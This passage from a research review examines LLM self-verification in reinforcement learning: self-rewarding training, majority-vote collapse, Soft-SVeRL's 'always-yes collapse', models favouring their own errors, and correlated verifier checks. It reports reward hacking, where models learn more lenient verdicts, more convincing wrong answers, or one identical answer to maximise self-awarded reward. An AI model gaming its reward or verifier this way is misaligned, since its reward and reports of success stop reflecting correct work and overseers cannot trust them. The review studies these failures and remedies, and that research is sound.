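Singh and colleagues gave every training method eight samples per problem. Solution-only training used all eight for solutions, while the joint methods used four for solutions and four for verdicts. The table shows V1-PairRL's advantage in percentage points.

| Comparison | LiveCodeBench, older | LiveCodeBench, newer | CodeContests |
|---|---|---|---|
| single attempt, against solving-only training | +2.9 | +2.7 | +8.7 |
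| best of 16, against joint training on single ratings | +6.5 | +6.8 | +7.3 |

The second row compares whole systems. Each jointly trained model selected solutions using the judging method it had learned, and V1-PairRL ran a tournament of 32 comparisons among 16 solutions. Some of its advantage therefore comes from the tournament, which also helps untrained models. When the solving-only model used the same tournament, V1-PairRL still did better, by 3.6 points on one of the LiveCodeBench sets.

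The gains on single attempts are more surprising, because V1-PairRL was trained on half as many solutions. But training lengthened the models' reasoning, and the solving-only model hit the length limit especially often. When that happened, the researchers told the model to answer immediately and allowed it 2,000 more tokens. Some of V1-PairRL's advantage might therefore come from finishing its reasoning within the limit more often.

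A further experiment tested whether the verifier needs the model's latest solutions. The researchers had the original model write eight solutions per problem before training and used these for all the comparisons. The model trained this way did worse on all three problem sets than the one that compared its latest solutions. This agrees with the results from *Generate & Rank* and RISE, although the old solutions probably also contained a different mix of correct and incorrect answers.

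### Letting the model grade its own responses

V1-PairRL depends on unit tests, which most tasks don't have. *Self-Rewarding Language Models* (Yuan, Pang and colleagues, 2024) used the model's own judgments instead. After a first round of supervised training, Llama 2 70B went through two rounds of writing responses to instructions, grading them, and training on its preferences with DPO, which makes preferred responses more probable and rejected ones less probable. The model improved at both following instructions and judging responses. It outperformed Claude 2 and an early GPT-4 on AlpacaEval 2.0, but that leaderboard also relies on a language model's preferences, so a response that merely looks better could score higher.

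A similar experiment on GSM8K, where every problem has a known correct answer, shows that this can happen. Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, had Qwen3-4B answer without written reasoning, which kept its accuracy low, and then judge its own answers. After two rounds of DPO on these judgments, the model accepted 93.8% of its answers, up from 71.6%, while its accuracy went from 20.9% to 20.2%.

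With *p* as the solver's accuracy, T as the true positive rate and F as the false positive rate, the gap between the share of answers accepted and the share that are correct is

gap = (1 − p)F − p(1 − T).

The gap can't exceed 1 − p, so reward can't be inflated much when the solver is usually right. When Zhou allowed written reasoning, accuracy before training was 84% and the gap after training was 0.09.

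The inflation came from more convincing wrong answers as well as more lenient judging. Zhou gave the new wrong answers to a frozen copy of the original judge, which accepted 89% of them, compared with 65% of the wrong answers from before training. As a control, Zhou trained the same model on true labels, which raised accuracy by about 3 points and left the gap almost unchanged.

### Rewarding agreement

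Majority-vote training uses agreement among the model's own answers instead of a judge. The model answers a problem many times, and each answer that matches the most common one earns a reward of 1. Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B this way in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025), with 32 answers per problem. When the model trained on either of two problem sets, its best accuracy on held-out tests matched what training with true labels achieved. When it trained on a third, harder set, DAPO's 17,398 problems, accuracy peaked after 400 to 600 steps and then collapsed.

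The collapsed model wrote almost random text followed by the same final answer to nearly every problem. This maximizes a reward for agreement, because identical answers always agree. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) gives an example in which a model worked out the right result for a problem about a sugar solution, 68.4 grams, and the right formula for a problem about a spinning wheel. It then gave 0 as the final answer to both and received the full reward.

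Sharpening explains why a model becomes more certain of its most common answer to each problem, but not why it would give the same answer to all of them. Collapse appears to depend on the number of training problems. In *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, training for 600 steps was stable on 32 or 128 problems but led to collapse on 512 or more. With 32 problems, the model improved on other tests even when almost all the initial majority answers were wrong. On the full set, the most stable settings tested only delayed collapse to about 1,000 steps.

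*Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (Ding, 2026) offers an explanation based on a simplified model. Each problem has two possible answers and its own parameter. All problems also share one parameter, which could represent a general preference for a certain answer, and λ measures how strongly it affects each problem. With N problems, each problem's own parameter receives 1/N of the training signal, while the shared parameter receives the signal from all of them. A larger set of problems therefore gives a shared preference more time to grow before the individual answers settle.

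If the model gives its favorite answer to a problem with probability *p* and the vote uses three samples, the average push towards that answer is

F(p) = p(1 − p)(2p − 1).

This push is strongest, at 0.096, when *p* is about 0.79. In Ding's simulations, collapse begins at roughly

N = 2.6 ÷ (λ² × log(0.096 ÷ F(p))),

where *p* is the starting probability. For *p* = 0.62, N is about 500 if λ is 0.1 and about 120 if λ is 0.2. If *p* starts above 0.79, a small shared preference dies out and there is no collapse.

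Ding also trained a small transformer, the type of network behind language models. Removing the shared direction prevented collapse and restoring it brought the collapse back, which supports the mechanism. But predictions based on the network's initial state underestimated how often it would collapse. A bonus for varied answers stopped the drift towards a single answer, but another shared pattern took over and accuracy still fell.

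On this account, wrong votes do the most damage when they push training in the same direction across many problems. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026) also examines whether the errors in majority-vote rewards have a shared component across a batch. Errors without a shared component can partly cancel when the training algorithm averages over the batch.

Shafayat and colleagues tested three remedies:

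- They stopped training when accuracy peaked on a labeled sample containing 1% of the DAPO problems, or about 174 problems. The peak came at almost the same step on the other test sets.
- They took the majority answers from the original model and kept them fixed throughout training. This was much more stable and about as accurate, so updating the votes had added little.
- They trained only on the easiest third of the problems, which delayed the collapse. They could identify these problems without labels by the size of the majority.

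*Co-rewarding* (2025) instead compares votes on a problem with votes on a rephrased version of it. Its votes stayed accurate on three Qwen models where the accuracy of ordinary majority voting fell sharply.

### When a more lenient verdict earns more

The incentive is most direct when the same weights produce both the answer and the verdict that determines its reward. Suppose a model answers Tina's problem with 14 half the time and 11 the other half, and each accepted answer earns a reward of 1.

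| Change | Chance of accepting 14 | Chance of accepting 11 | Accuracy | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0.9 | 0.3 | 50% | 0.60 |
| perfect verdicts | 1 | 0 | 50% | 0.50 |
| more lenient verdicts | 1 | 0.9 | 50% | 0.95 |
| better answers, same verdicts | 0.9 | 0.3 | 80% | 0.78 |

Judging answers more leniently raises the model's reward more than getting much better at solving does, and judging them perfectly lowers the reward. If the model learns to accept both answers every time, all the rewards are equal and the solver stops learning. With true labels, accepting the wrong answer, 11, would earn nothing.

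Dash, Clavier and colleagues (2026), in *Soft-SVeRL*, call the end result always-yes collapse. They trained Cohere's Command R7B model to follow instructions such as "write exactly three bullet points" or "do not use the word *travel*". DeepSeek-R1 turned each prompt into a checklist beforehand, and the verifier answered yes or no to each item. A response earned the full reward if it passed every item and partial credit otherwise.

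Checklists made the verdicts more reliable. When GPT-OSS-20B judged whole responses, it accepted 48% of those that followed all the rules and 34% of those that didn't. When it judged one checklist item at a time, it accepted 87% of satisfied items and 28% of unsatisfied ones. Part of this difference arises because a verifier that judges the whole response may also object to its content, which the rules don't cover.

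Without safeguards, training the model on its own verdicts lowered its score from 73.9% to 55.1% by step 400 on IFEval, a test of 541 prompts whose instructions a program can check. Dash and colleagues say this happened because the model tends to be overconfident about the kinds of responses it writes most easily, and because an update to the shared weights can raise the reward by making the verifier more permissive.

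How directly joint training encourages leniency depends on which text the update covers. GRPO raises reward only by reinforcing text that earned it. If the update covers only the responses, the verifier can become more lenient only as a side effect of changes to the shared weights. If it also covers the verdicts and gives them the same reward, a "yes" receives more reward than a "no", so training favors leniency directly. Dash and colleagues describe the failed run as optimizing both roles jointly on the verifier's own reward, which suggests that its verdicts were rewarded this way.

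When a fixed copy of the original model judged the solutions, the score after 200 steps was 73.8%, almost the same as before training, so a weak verifier doesn't by itself explain the fall in score.

Self-awarded reward also does not always lead to collapse. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* used a model's own verdicts as the reward on Countdown, where checking a solution takes little arithmetic. Reward accuracy fell around step 200, as the model began to exploit its verifier, but then recovered to somewhat above 50%. The share of correct solutions rose throughout. An instruction-trained model with 1.7 billion parameters improved from just over 60% to more than 80%. The corresponding base model succeeded with only one of two verification prompts.

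### Three safeguards in Soft-SVeRL

Soft-SVeRL tries to keep the shared verifier strict with repeated verdicts, practice at judging, and a penalty on suspicious acceptances. The last two are part of its objective:

objective = solving term + λᵥ × verdict term − λₚ × penalty term.

The verifier answers each checklist item several times. An item passes if at least 75% of the answers are "yes", so a single lenient answer rarely determines the reward.

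The verdict term rewards the model for correctly judging two kinds of examples. Some come from a fixed collection with true labels for each checklist item. The others are the model's recent responses, which it labels with its own votes. An item becomes a positive example if at least 75% of the votes are "yes" and a negative example if at most 37.5% are. The method leaves out items in between. The recent examples train the verifier on the kinds of responses it currently has to judge, but a mistake that the model accepts almost every time gets a positive label.

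The penalty term discourages "yes" votes on responses that failed at least one item. Suppose a prompt asks for three bullet points and a mention of Paris, and forbids the word "travel". A response meets the first two requirements but contains "travel". The verifier votes three times on each item, giving three, three and one "yes" votes. The penalty discourages all seven, although six are correct, so a penalty that is too strong could make the verifier reject good work. If all nine votes are "yes", the response counts as a success and the penalty doesn't apply. The penalty can therefore slow the verifier from becoming more lenient, but once the verifier accepts everything, only the examples with true labels still discourage leniency.

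The next table shows IFEval scores after 100 steps as Dash and colleagues adjusted the method.

| Version | IFEval (%) |
|---|---|
| starting model | 73.89 |
| labeled examples, three votes per item, λₚ = 0.5 | 74.77 |
| penalty weight lowered to λₚ = 0.1 | 75.56 |
| recent responses added | 76.27 |
| eight votes per item instead of three | 77.02 |

Each adjustment added less than a point, or about four of the 541 prompts, so it is uncertain how much any one of them contributed. These runs also ended at step 100, while the collapsed run reached its low point by step 400. The results show that the model can improve for a while when trained on its own verdicts, but they do not show that the safeguards prevent a later collapse.

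Separate verifiers did much better, though they had more training steps. All the runs in this table used checklists except the last, which used the true rules.

| Source of the reward | IFEval after 200 steps (%) | IFEval after 500 steps (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 82.4 | 84.2 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 84.0 | 85.0 |
| rule-checking program | 87.2 | 88.9 |

Soft-SVeRL's best score of 77.0% came after half as many steps as the score in the middle column, so the table can't show how much of the difference is due to the verifier. But the fixed copy of the starting model, which also had 200 steps, produced no gain, so the quality of the verdicts matters a great deal.

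### The labels each remedy needs

| Remedy | What it is meant to prevent | Outside labels needed during training |
|---|---|---|
| cutoff in V1-PairRL's reward | middling scores | a test result for every solution judged |
| at least one correct solution per pair | empty programs | a test result for every solution paired |
| early stopping | collapse under majority voting | a small labeled set |
| fixed votes from the original model | collapse under majority voting | none |
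| easier problems | collapse under majority voting | none if chosen by the size of the majority |
| votes on rephrased problems | collapse under majority voting | none |
| Soft-SVeRL's labeled examples | always-yes collapse | true labels for checklist items |
| Soft-SVeRL's repeated votes, recent responses and penalty | always-yes collapse | none of their own, but tested only alongside labeled examples |

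The remedies that don't use labels work for fewer tasks. Majority voting requires short final answers that a program can compare, which rules out most instruction-following and programming tasks. Fixing the votes before training also limits what the model can learn, because a wrong majority answer stays wrong throughout training.

Besides labels, Soft-SVeRL needs a stronger model to write its checklists. When GPT-OSS-20B was the verifier, the score after 200 steps was 82.4% with DeepSeek-R1's checklists and 75.1% with checklists from the starting model. Dash and colleagues also chose the penalty weight of 0.1 by comparing scores on IFEval, so that choice relied on a program that gives the correct verdicts.

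## Whether models accept their own errors more readily than others' errors

In Soft-SVeRL, the shared model became more lenient when trained on its own verdicts, until the researchers added safeguards. A verifier with no incentive to be lenient might still accept wrong answers if it shares the solver's weights and therefore its misconceptions.

### The argument from shared weights

The argument has two premises and a conclusion:

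1. A model's errors mostly come from systematic gaps, such as a false belief or a habit of misreading certain phrases, rather than from bad luck in sampling.
2. A verifier with the same weights has the same gaps.
3. The verifier will therefore tend to accept the errors that it most needs to catch.

In the worst case, the gap is a blind spot, a class of errors that a verifier accepts however often it judges them.

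A calculation shows how much the first premise matters. Suppose a verifier checks each answer by solving the problem again and comparing the results. The model gives the wrong answer 11 to Tina's problem in 90% of attempts. It gets a second problem wrong in 10% of attempts, always with the same wrong answer. Nine in ten of its errors come from Tina's problem, where the verifier usually repeats them. Its false positive rate is therefore 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82%, although the model is wrong only half the time overall. A different model with the two error rates swapped would be just as accurate but would accept only 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 18% of these errors. If both models instead got each problem wrong half the time at random, both would accept 50%, and sharing weights would make no difference.

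*Verification Mirage* (Jin, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence that errors are systematic. The researchers took 1,503 wrong answers that six models had given to questions about medical images, and had each model retry the questions it had missed without seeing its first answers. The second answer was correct only 8% of the time, and it repeated the original error, or was compatible with it, 76% of the time. These figures may overstate how persistent the errors are, because at least one version of the test reused the original prompt with no randomness in sampling, which tends to reproduce the same answer.

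Models detect some errors more easily than others. *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (2026) reports that self-verification was less stable on TruthfulQA, whose questions invite popular misconceptions, than on a set of school science questions. Models may be able to notice when their reasoning is fragile but not when a fluent answer is false. This explanation is uncertain because the two sets also differ in other ways.

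### Why the same weights can give a different verdict

Judging an answer is a different task from producing it, so a model may fail at one but not the other. Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors*, compare this to the difference between recognizing a fact and recalling it. They had Google's Gemma 3 27B answer 7,227 trivia questions and then judge its answers. The model accepted 98% of its correct answers and 68% of its wrong ones. Among the wrong answers, the model's stated confidence predicted which ones it would reject, but the probability it had originally assigned to them did not. The model therefore judged its answers using information that was not in the original probability.

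But the model still accepted two thirds of its own errors. It was much stricter with wrong answers it hadn't written. The reported sensitivity and leniency imply that it accepted about 31% of the most plausible ones and 1% of the unrelated ones. Kumaran and colleagues attribute these differences to plausibility. A model usually finds its own wrong answers especially plausible, so the experiment doesn't show that authorship itself matters.

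The same model can also behave differently when given a fresh prompt. *Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) placed identical errors either in the user's message or in the model's own response. Across 14 open models without reasoning training, accuracy was on average 64.5% lower in relative terms when the error was in the model's response. At that rate, a model that was right 60% of the time after a user's error would be right about 21% of the time after its own. Adding the word "Wait" removed most of the difference, and models trained to reason showed little or none.

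However, Tsui planted these errors. When models were given their own natural, uncorrected errors in a fresh prompt, as part of a user's message, they caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of them. This is consistent with the argument from shared weights, but the test didn't include a different model, which might have missed the same errors.

Training on labeled errors can target the gaps directly. In work by Chen and colleagues and in LaSeR, for example, it made small models much better at judging their own solutions. This training changes the shared weights, so the second premise doesn't imply that the gaps are permanent. But the training requires labels that identify the errors and, with GRPO, at least an occasional correct rejection to reinforce.

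### Comparing verifiers within and across families

Lu and colleagues tested 37 models on nine sets of problems, ranging from Sudoku and school arithmetic to graduate-level science. Their main comparison used 21 models trained beyond the base stage, from the Llama 3, Qwen2.5, Qwen3 and DeepSeek families. Each model judged its own answers, answers from other models in its family, and answers from other families. The prompt described every answer as a student's, so it didn't indicate which model had written it.

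Verifier gain was smallest when models judged their own solutions and largest when they judged solutions from other model families. Models that were better at solving problems accepted a larger share of the wrong answers from themselves and their own family, but a slightly smaller share of those from other families.

This pattern fits the argument, but the strength of the solver could also explain much of it. When a strong model judges its own answers, the errors are likely to be subtler, as Zhou and colleagues found, and its high accuracy leaves less room for improvement. When it judges answers from other model families, those answers come from both strong and weak solvers. A strong model could therefore gain little from judging itself even if it treated its own answers the same as other models' answers.

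Lu and colleagues also measured how similar 12 models' solutions were, using a separate model to turn each solution into a list of numbers representing its content and wording, then comparing the lists. In both the 24 same-family pairs and the 108 cross-family pairs, verifiers accepted more wrong answers from solvers whose solutions resembled their own. Verifier gain fell as similarity rose in the cross-family pairs, but the gains in the same-family pairs were too small to show a clear trend.

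Greater similarity on a second measure, based on the probability that the verifier assigns to the solver's text, was also associated with more false acceptances. Solver strength could again explain part of this relationship, because two strong models may write similar solutions and also make subtler errors. The analysis excludes models judging their own solutions, so it supports the argument only indirectly.

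Some cross-family pairs may also share a base model, because the "DeepSeek" family consists of Qwen models that DeepSeek trained on R1's traces. This would tend to understate any difference between cross-family verification and self-verification.

Lu and colleagues studied reasoning training by comparing base and post-trained versions of Qwen2.5 and Qwen3. Average solving accuracy rose by 8.2% for Qwen2.5 and 35.4% for Qwen3. The trained models accepted more of their own correct answers, but also more of their own wrong ones, and verifier gain from self-verification fell. Verifier gain rose when they judged answers from other model families, especially for Qwen3, so reasoning training didn't make the models worse judges in general.

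### When the solver has already checked

Lu and colleagues suggest that some models gain little from a second check because they have already checked their work while solving. They found phrases such as "wait" and "let me check" in 96% of Qwen3's outputs and 73% of DeepSeek's, but in only 1% to 2% of those from Llama 3 and Qwen2.5.

Checking for errors while solving can raise a model's false positive rate, the share of wrong solutions it accepts, even if it verifies exactly as before. Suppose a model gets 20 of 100 problems wrong, and a check has an 80% chance of catching each of ten of these errors but never catches the other ten. A verifier using this check would catch 8 of the 20 errors on average, for a false positive rate of 60%. If the model also runs the check while solving and repairs every error it catches, 12 errors remain on average. A second check catches only 1.6 of these on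 average, so the false positive rate rises to 87%.

This explanation is compatible with shared gaps. The errors that survive are mostly those that the model's own checks miss, and a verifier with different gaps might catch some of them. However, a second check may add little because the first one was useful, rather than because the model is a poor judge.

However, the evidence for earlier checking is weak. The keywords show only that a model reflected, and reflection seldom changed the answer in Kang and colleagues' traces. The four families also differ in many other ways. Comparing Qwen3 models with and without a reasoning trace would be a better test, since the same model can answer in both modes.

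### The same wrong answers, judged by every model

A stricter test is to check whether a model accepts its own answers, when they are known to be wrong, more readily than other models accept those same answers. Comparing a model's verdicts on its own errors with its verdicts on others' errors isn't enough.

| Verifier | Accepts A's errors | Accepts B's errors |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 80% | 50% |
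| Model B | 67% | 33% |

Models A and B both accept A's errors more often than B's. When A is the verifier, the odds of acceptance (the share accepted divided by the share rejected) are 4 for A's errors and 1 for B's. When B is the verifier, they are 2 for A's errors and 0.5 for B's. A's errors have four times the odds of acceptance with either verifier, so neither model treats its own errors specially. A seems to favor its own errors because they are more convincing, and it is also the more lenient verifier.

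Jin and colleagues had six open models with up to about 8 billion parameters judge one another's wrong answers to questions from five medical image datasets. Every model judged all 20,394 wrong answers, which produced 122,364 verdicts. The verifier saw the image, the question and the answer in a fresh context, with no information about the author. The researchers then fitted a statistical model of the form

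log-odds of acceptance = verifier's leniency + how convincing the solver's errors are + dataset effect + extra leniency towards own errors,

with further terms for individual questions and answers. In the invented example, the extra leniency would be zero. In the actual data, it was positive for all six models.

The adjusted odds ratio is how many times higher the odds of acceptance are when the verifier wrote the error. The last column of the table illustrates this ratio for a question on which the verifier would accept 60% of comparable errors by other models.

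| Verifier | Adjusted odds ratio | Own errors accepted if the rate for others is 60% |
|---|---|---|
| Lingshu-7B | 2.32 | 78% |
| Phi-4-Multimodal | 2.37 | 78% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 3.17 | 83% |
| HuatuoGPT-Vision-7B | 4.36 | 87% |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 5.38 | 89% |
| MedGemma-1.5-4B | 8.53 | 93% |

This is stronger evidence than the comparison of families because solver strength can't easily explain it. If a model's errors were simply harder to detect, the other five verifiers would also accept them more often, and the term for that solver would account for the difference.

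The models may also favor their own answers, whether right or wrong. Jin and colleagues tested this with 1,200 answers, half of them correct. After adjustment, verifiers accepted their own wrong answers 17.6 points more often than other models' wrong answers, on average. For correct answers, the difference was 10.5 points, more than half as large.

The remaining difference of 7.1 points was statistically significant for the six models together but not for any single model after correction for multiple tests. Without Gemma-4, the average difference would be 3.3 points.

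If a model verifies a solution by solving the problem again, we would expect it to favor its own answers, since it would accept whatever answer it tends to give, right or wrong. This agreement is harmless when the answer is right, but it makes the verdict less informative because the verdict partly reflects what the model would have answered.

The results may not extend to mathematics and code, or to larger models judging written solutions. The models had to answer concisely, so the verifier had little reasoning to inspect. They were also poor verifiers, accepting an average of 71% of their own wrong answers. In a separate comparison of five models, the false acceptance rate was 22 to 34 percentage points higher on medical images than on general ones.

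### Text, code and proofs

Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, ran a related test with text. A judge model chose between its own wrong answer and another model's correct answer. The researchers then replaced the judge's answer with a third model's wrong answer to the same question. A judge that favored its own errors would choose its own wrong answer more often than the replacement.

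The results in the table are averages over 11 judges from the Qwen2.5, Llama 3 and Gemma 2 families. MBPP+ is a set of programming problems, and MMLU is a set of multiple-choice questions on many subjects.

| Problem set | Average probability of choosing own wrong answer (%) | Excess over another model's wrong answer (points) | Judges with a significant excess |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 39.4 | 2.0 | 2 of 11 |
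| MBPP+ | 32.7 | 4.4 | 7 of 11 |
| MMLU | 49.1 | 6.9 | 7 of 11 |

On MATH-500, the judges often chose their own wrong answers, but they chose other models' wrong answers about as often. Most of the apparent favoritism came from the difficulty of judging problems that the judge had failed to solve. Across all the experiments, only 10.4% of the measured self-preference exceeded the baseline rate of choosing other models' wrong answers.

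The excess was larger for some big models, reaching 19 points for Qwen2.5-72B and 23 for Llama-3.3-70B on MMLU. The analysis doesn't compare how other judges responded to the same answers, so subtler errors could explain part of this. The task also differs from ordinary self-verification because the judge sees a correct answer beside the wrong one, which might make the wrong one easier to reject.

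The results for newer and much stronger models are mixed. In *Hard2Verify*, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 each judged the steps of competition proofs written by each of the three. Gemini caught a smaller share of the errors in its own proofs than in the other models' proofs, as the argument predicts. But GPT-5 also did worst on Gemini's proofs rather than its own. All three models, including Claude, found errors most easily in the proofs by Claude, the weakest solver.

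As in the invented example, which model wrote the proof seems to matter more than whether the verifier wrote it. Gemini accepted 92.9% of the correct steps in its own proofs but only 85.1% of those in GPT-5's, which could reflect a general preference for its own work. With three models and 200 proofs, differences between the solvers could hide a moderate preference among models for their own errors. Jin and colleagues estimate that preference separately from the verifier's leniency and the solver's strength, but *Hard2Verify* doesn't.

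### Separating weights, style and context

When a model judges an answer it has just written, the solver and verifier share the same weights, writing style and conversation context. Any of these could make the verifier lenient, but starting a new conversation removes only the shared context.

Tsui's experiment shows that shared context can matter even when the text is identical. Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) similarly found in *Self-Attribution Bias* that models judge an action more leniently when it appears in their own earlier turn, but that telling them explicitly that they wrote it has little effect.

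A model doesn't necessarily resist correction because it can still see the conversation in which it wrote a draft. In *Self-Preference Is Weak or Absent in Verifiable Instruction-Following Revision*, Guey and Bougault (2026) had four models write texts under rules that a program could check, such as using only capital letters. The program identified texts that broke a rule and edits that fixed them. Models rejected 15.3% of the fixes to their own drafts when deciding in the original conversation. Other models, shown the same drafts in a new conversation, rejected 20.4%. The difference was not statistically significant, and some of it reflects how strict the other models were in general. But the models were shown the fixes, so the experiment doesn't test whether they would have noticed the errors themselves.

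A verifier may also prefer a familiar style. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) compared outputs that the judge found similarly predictable. Self-preference should disappear in this comparison if familiarity causes all of it. Among the most predictable outputs, the measure of self-preference was still 1.48 for code but only 1.03 for health questions, where 1 means no preference. Self-preference was also stronger for outputs that the judge recognized as its own. Recognition might cause the preference, or the same features of the text might cause both.

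Roytburg and colleagues got similar, though less precise, results when they compared the judge's wrong answer only with answers that made the same mistake. Where the judge still favors its own answer in that comparison, the wording or reasoning must be the cause, because the conclusions are the same. Measures of similarity between whole solutions, such as the one Lu and colleagues used, can't distinguish a shared style from a shared error.

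The medical image experiment comes closest to isolating the role of the weights. It used a fresh context, hid who wrote each answer, and involved short answers with little room for a distinctive style. Some preference for familiar wording may remain, but it can't explain why the models often repeated their errors without seeing their first answers. Shared gaps are therefore a plausible cause of at least part of the effect.

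## What shared errors cost, and what restores independence

If a model misses some of its own errors, a developer could have it check each answer several times and keep only the answers that pass every check. How much this helps depends on whether the checks make their mistakes independently. Two checks have conditionally independent errors if passing one doesn't change a wrong answer's chance of passing the other. If two such checks each accept 44% of wrong answers, about 19% (0.44 × 0.44) will pass both.

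A blind spot breaks this condition. Suppose 60% of a model's answers are right and always pass. One fifth of the wrong answers lie in a blind spot and also always pass, while the rest pass each check with probability 0.3. One check accepts 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.3 = 44% of the wrong answers, but 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.3² = 27% pass two checks. After *k* checks, the accuracy of the accepted answers is

accuracy = 0.6 ÷ (0.6 + 0.4 × (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.3ᵏ)).

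| Number of checks | Accuracy with the blind spot (%) | Accuracy with independent checks that each accept 44% of wrong answers (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 77.3 | 77.3 |
| 2 | 84.7 | 88.6 |
| 3 | 87.1 | 94.6 |
| 5 | 88.1 | 98.9 |
| 10 | 88.2 | 99.98 |

With the blind spot, accuracy can never exceed 0.6 ÷ 0.68 = 88.2%. The first check removes 56% of the wrong answers. The second removes only 38% of those that remain, because 45% of them are in the blind spot. After five checks, 99% of the remaining wrong answers are in the blind spot, so a sixth check would remove fewer than 1% of them.

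### A theory of correlated checks

Han (2026), in *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses*, generalizes this calculation. Each wrong answer has its own probability α of passing a check, and verdicts on the same answer are independent once α is fixed. If a share *p* of answers is right and right answers always pass, then

accuracy after *k* checks = p ÷ (p + (1 − p) × average of αᵏ).

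If α is the same for every wrong answer, the checks are independent. If α varies, the checks remove the easy-to-catch errors first, so each further check adds less evidence than the one before.

The ceiling depends only on *p* and the share *s* of wrong answers for which α is 1. Any number of checks can multiply the odds that an accepted answer is right by at most 1 ÷ *s*. In the example, *s* is one fifth, so the odds can rise from 1.5 to at most 7.5, an accuracy of 88.2%.

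Without a complete blind spot, accuracy still approaches 100%, but it can do so slowly. In one of Han's examples, half the answers are right, the average α is 0.3, and two verdicts on the same wrong answer have a correlation of 0.3. Ten of these checks give 98.2% accuracy, while ten independent checks would give 99.9994%. Once there are many checks, doubling their number in this example removes about as many errors as adding one independent check would.

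Extra checks can lower accuracy if they sometimes reject right answers. If each check in the first example rejected 10% of right answers at random, accuracy would peak at 83% after three checks and fall to 72% after ten, because the later checks would keep rejecting right answers without removing the blind spot.

To measure the correlation, a developer collects wrong answers from the solver and has the verifier judge each one twice, with some randomness in sampling. If *a* is the share accepted on a single check,

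correlation = (share accepted both times − a²) ÷ (a(1 − a)).

In the first example, this is (0.272 − 0.194) ÷ 0.246 = 0.32. The wrong answers have to be the solver's own, since errors from other sources may be easier to catch.

The ceiling is much harder to estimate. Han simulated one verifier that accepted 10% of the wrong answers every time and another that accepted the same 10% on 97% of tries. Their ceilings were 91% and 100%, but the two verifiers were nearly indistinguishable with five verdicts per answer, while 50 were enough to tell them apart.

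Han tested the method only on simulated data, so the size of real blind spots remains unknown. Han cites Tsui's figure of 64.5% as evidence that they are large, but misreads this relative drop in accuracy as the share of self-generated errors that survive self-checking.

### Checker errors within a GRPO group

Errors can also be correlated between different answers to the same problem, which matters for GRPO because it compares those answers. *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?* (Xin, 2026) studies 24,998 groups of eight solutions by Qwen2.5-1.5B. Its verifiers are rule-based checkers that compare final answers with a reference, so the results don't measure how a language model judges its own work.

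Xin estimates a correlation of 0.53 between checker errors in the same group. A standard formula from survey statistics converts this into an effective number of independent answers:

8 ÷ (1 + 7 × 0.53) = 1.70.

The correlation was between 0.66 and 0.69 for intervals and square roots, which a checker has to parse, and close to zero for answers with units or percent signs.

These figures may largely reflect differences between problems. If a checker errs on 90% of answers to one problem and 10% of answers to another, the pooled correlation is 0.64 even if its errors on each problem are independent. Xin acknowledges that the study doesn't separate out the effect of problem difficulty. The study also calculates the correlation from checker verdicts and reference answers, without human labels, so it is unclear how it distinguishes a checker's mistake from a solver's.

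Correlated mistakes in a group can remove the training signal, as when a strict checker rejects all eight answers because they are written as "0.5" instead of "1/2". Switching between Xin's four checkers reversed the sign of at least one advantage in at most 0.83% of groups.

### What the remedies change

An independent check can be useful even if it is weak. In the first example, replacing the fifth check with an independent one that accepts 70% of all wrong answers would raise accuracy from 88.1% to 91.2%, even though the original fifth check accepts only 44% of them.

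| Remedy | What it changes | What may still be shared | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| fresh context | the text the verifier sees | all the weights | processing the problem and answer again |
| another model family | weights and some training data | common misconceptions | a second model that judges well enough |
| separate verifier trained alongside the solver | weights | gaps from pretraining | training a second network |
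| reference solution | the information available | difficulty in using it | a correct solution to each problem |
| running code | the source of evidence | a misreading that also affects the test | a suitable test and a place to run it |

The easiest way to make a verifier more independent is to give it a fresh context. *VETR* (2026) tested this with an agent that edits 3D scenes by writing code. Across 280 tasks, giving the solver and verifier a shared memory instead of separate contexts raised two measures of error by 12.7% and 23.7%. Removing the visual verifier raised them by 6.6% and 28.2%, so on the first measure, a verifier that shared the solver's memory was worse than having no verifier.

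*VeriHarness* (2026) explains that a verifier with the same weights as the solver can still have an advantage, because it can compare several attempts and investigate where they disagree, or focus on one claim and look up evidence for it. Comparing attempts won't expose an error they all contain, but a checklist based on earlier failures might, because it can include requirements that none of the attempts met.

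Changing the model family should remove more of the shared gaps, and Lu and colleagues found that verifier gains were largest when the solver and verifier came from different families. But models from different families are not fully independent. Han cites a study by Guneet Kohli in which nine judges from seven families provided only about as much information as two independent votes.

The second model's ability also matters. *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* (2026) used a second model's uncertainty about an answer to predict whether the answer was right. Mistral-7B was right 66% of the time, much more often than OLMo-7B (39%) but only somewhat more often than Qwen-7B (59%). Its uncertainty predicted whether OLMo's answers were right better than OLMo's own uncertainty did (AUC 0.88 vs. 0.77), but it did worse than Qwen's own uncertainty on Qwen's answers (0.67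 vs. 0.82).

*VSTRESS* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) reports an error overlap of 0.78 for repeated checks by one model, 0.54 for models from the same family and 0.32 for models from different families. Overlap is expected to fall in this order, but a correlation coefficient in the same table rises from 0.21 to 0.69, which seems to contradict it. The figures are therefore weak evidence about how much independence a model from another family adds.

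### RL Tango: two networks trained in turn

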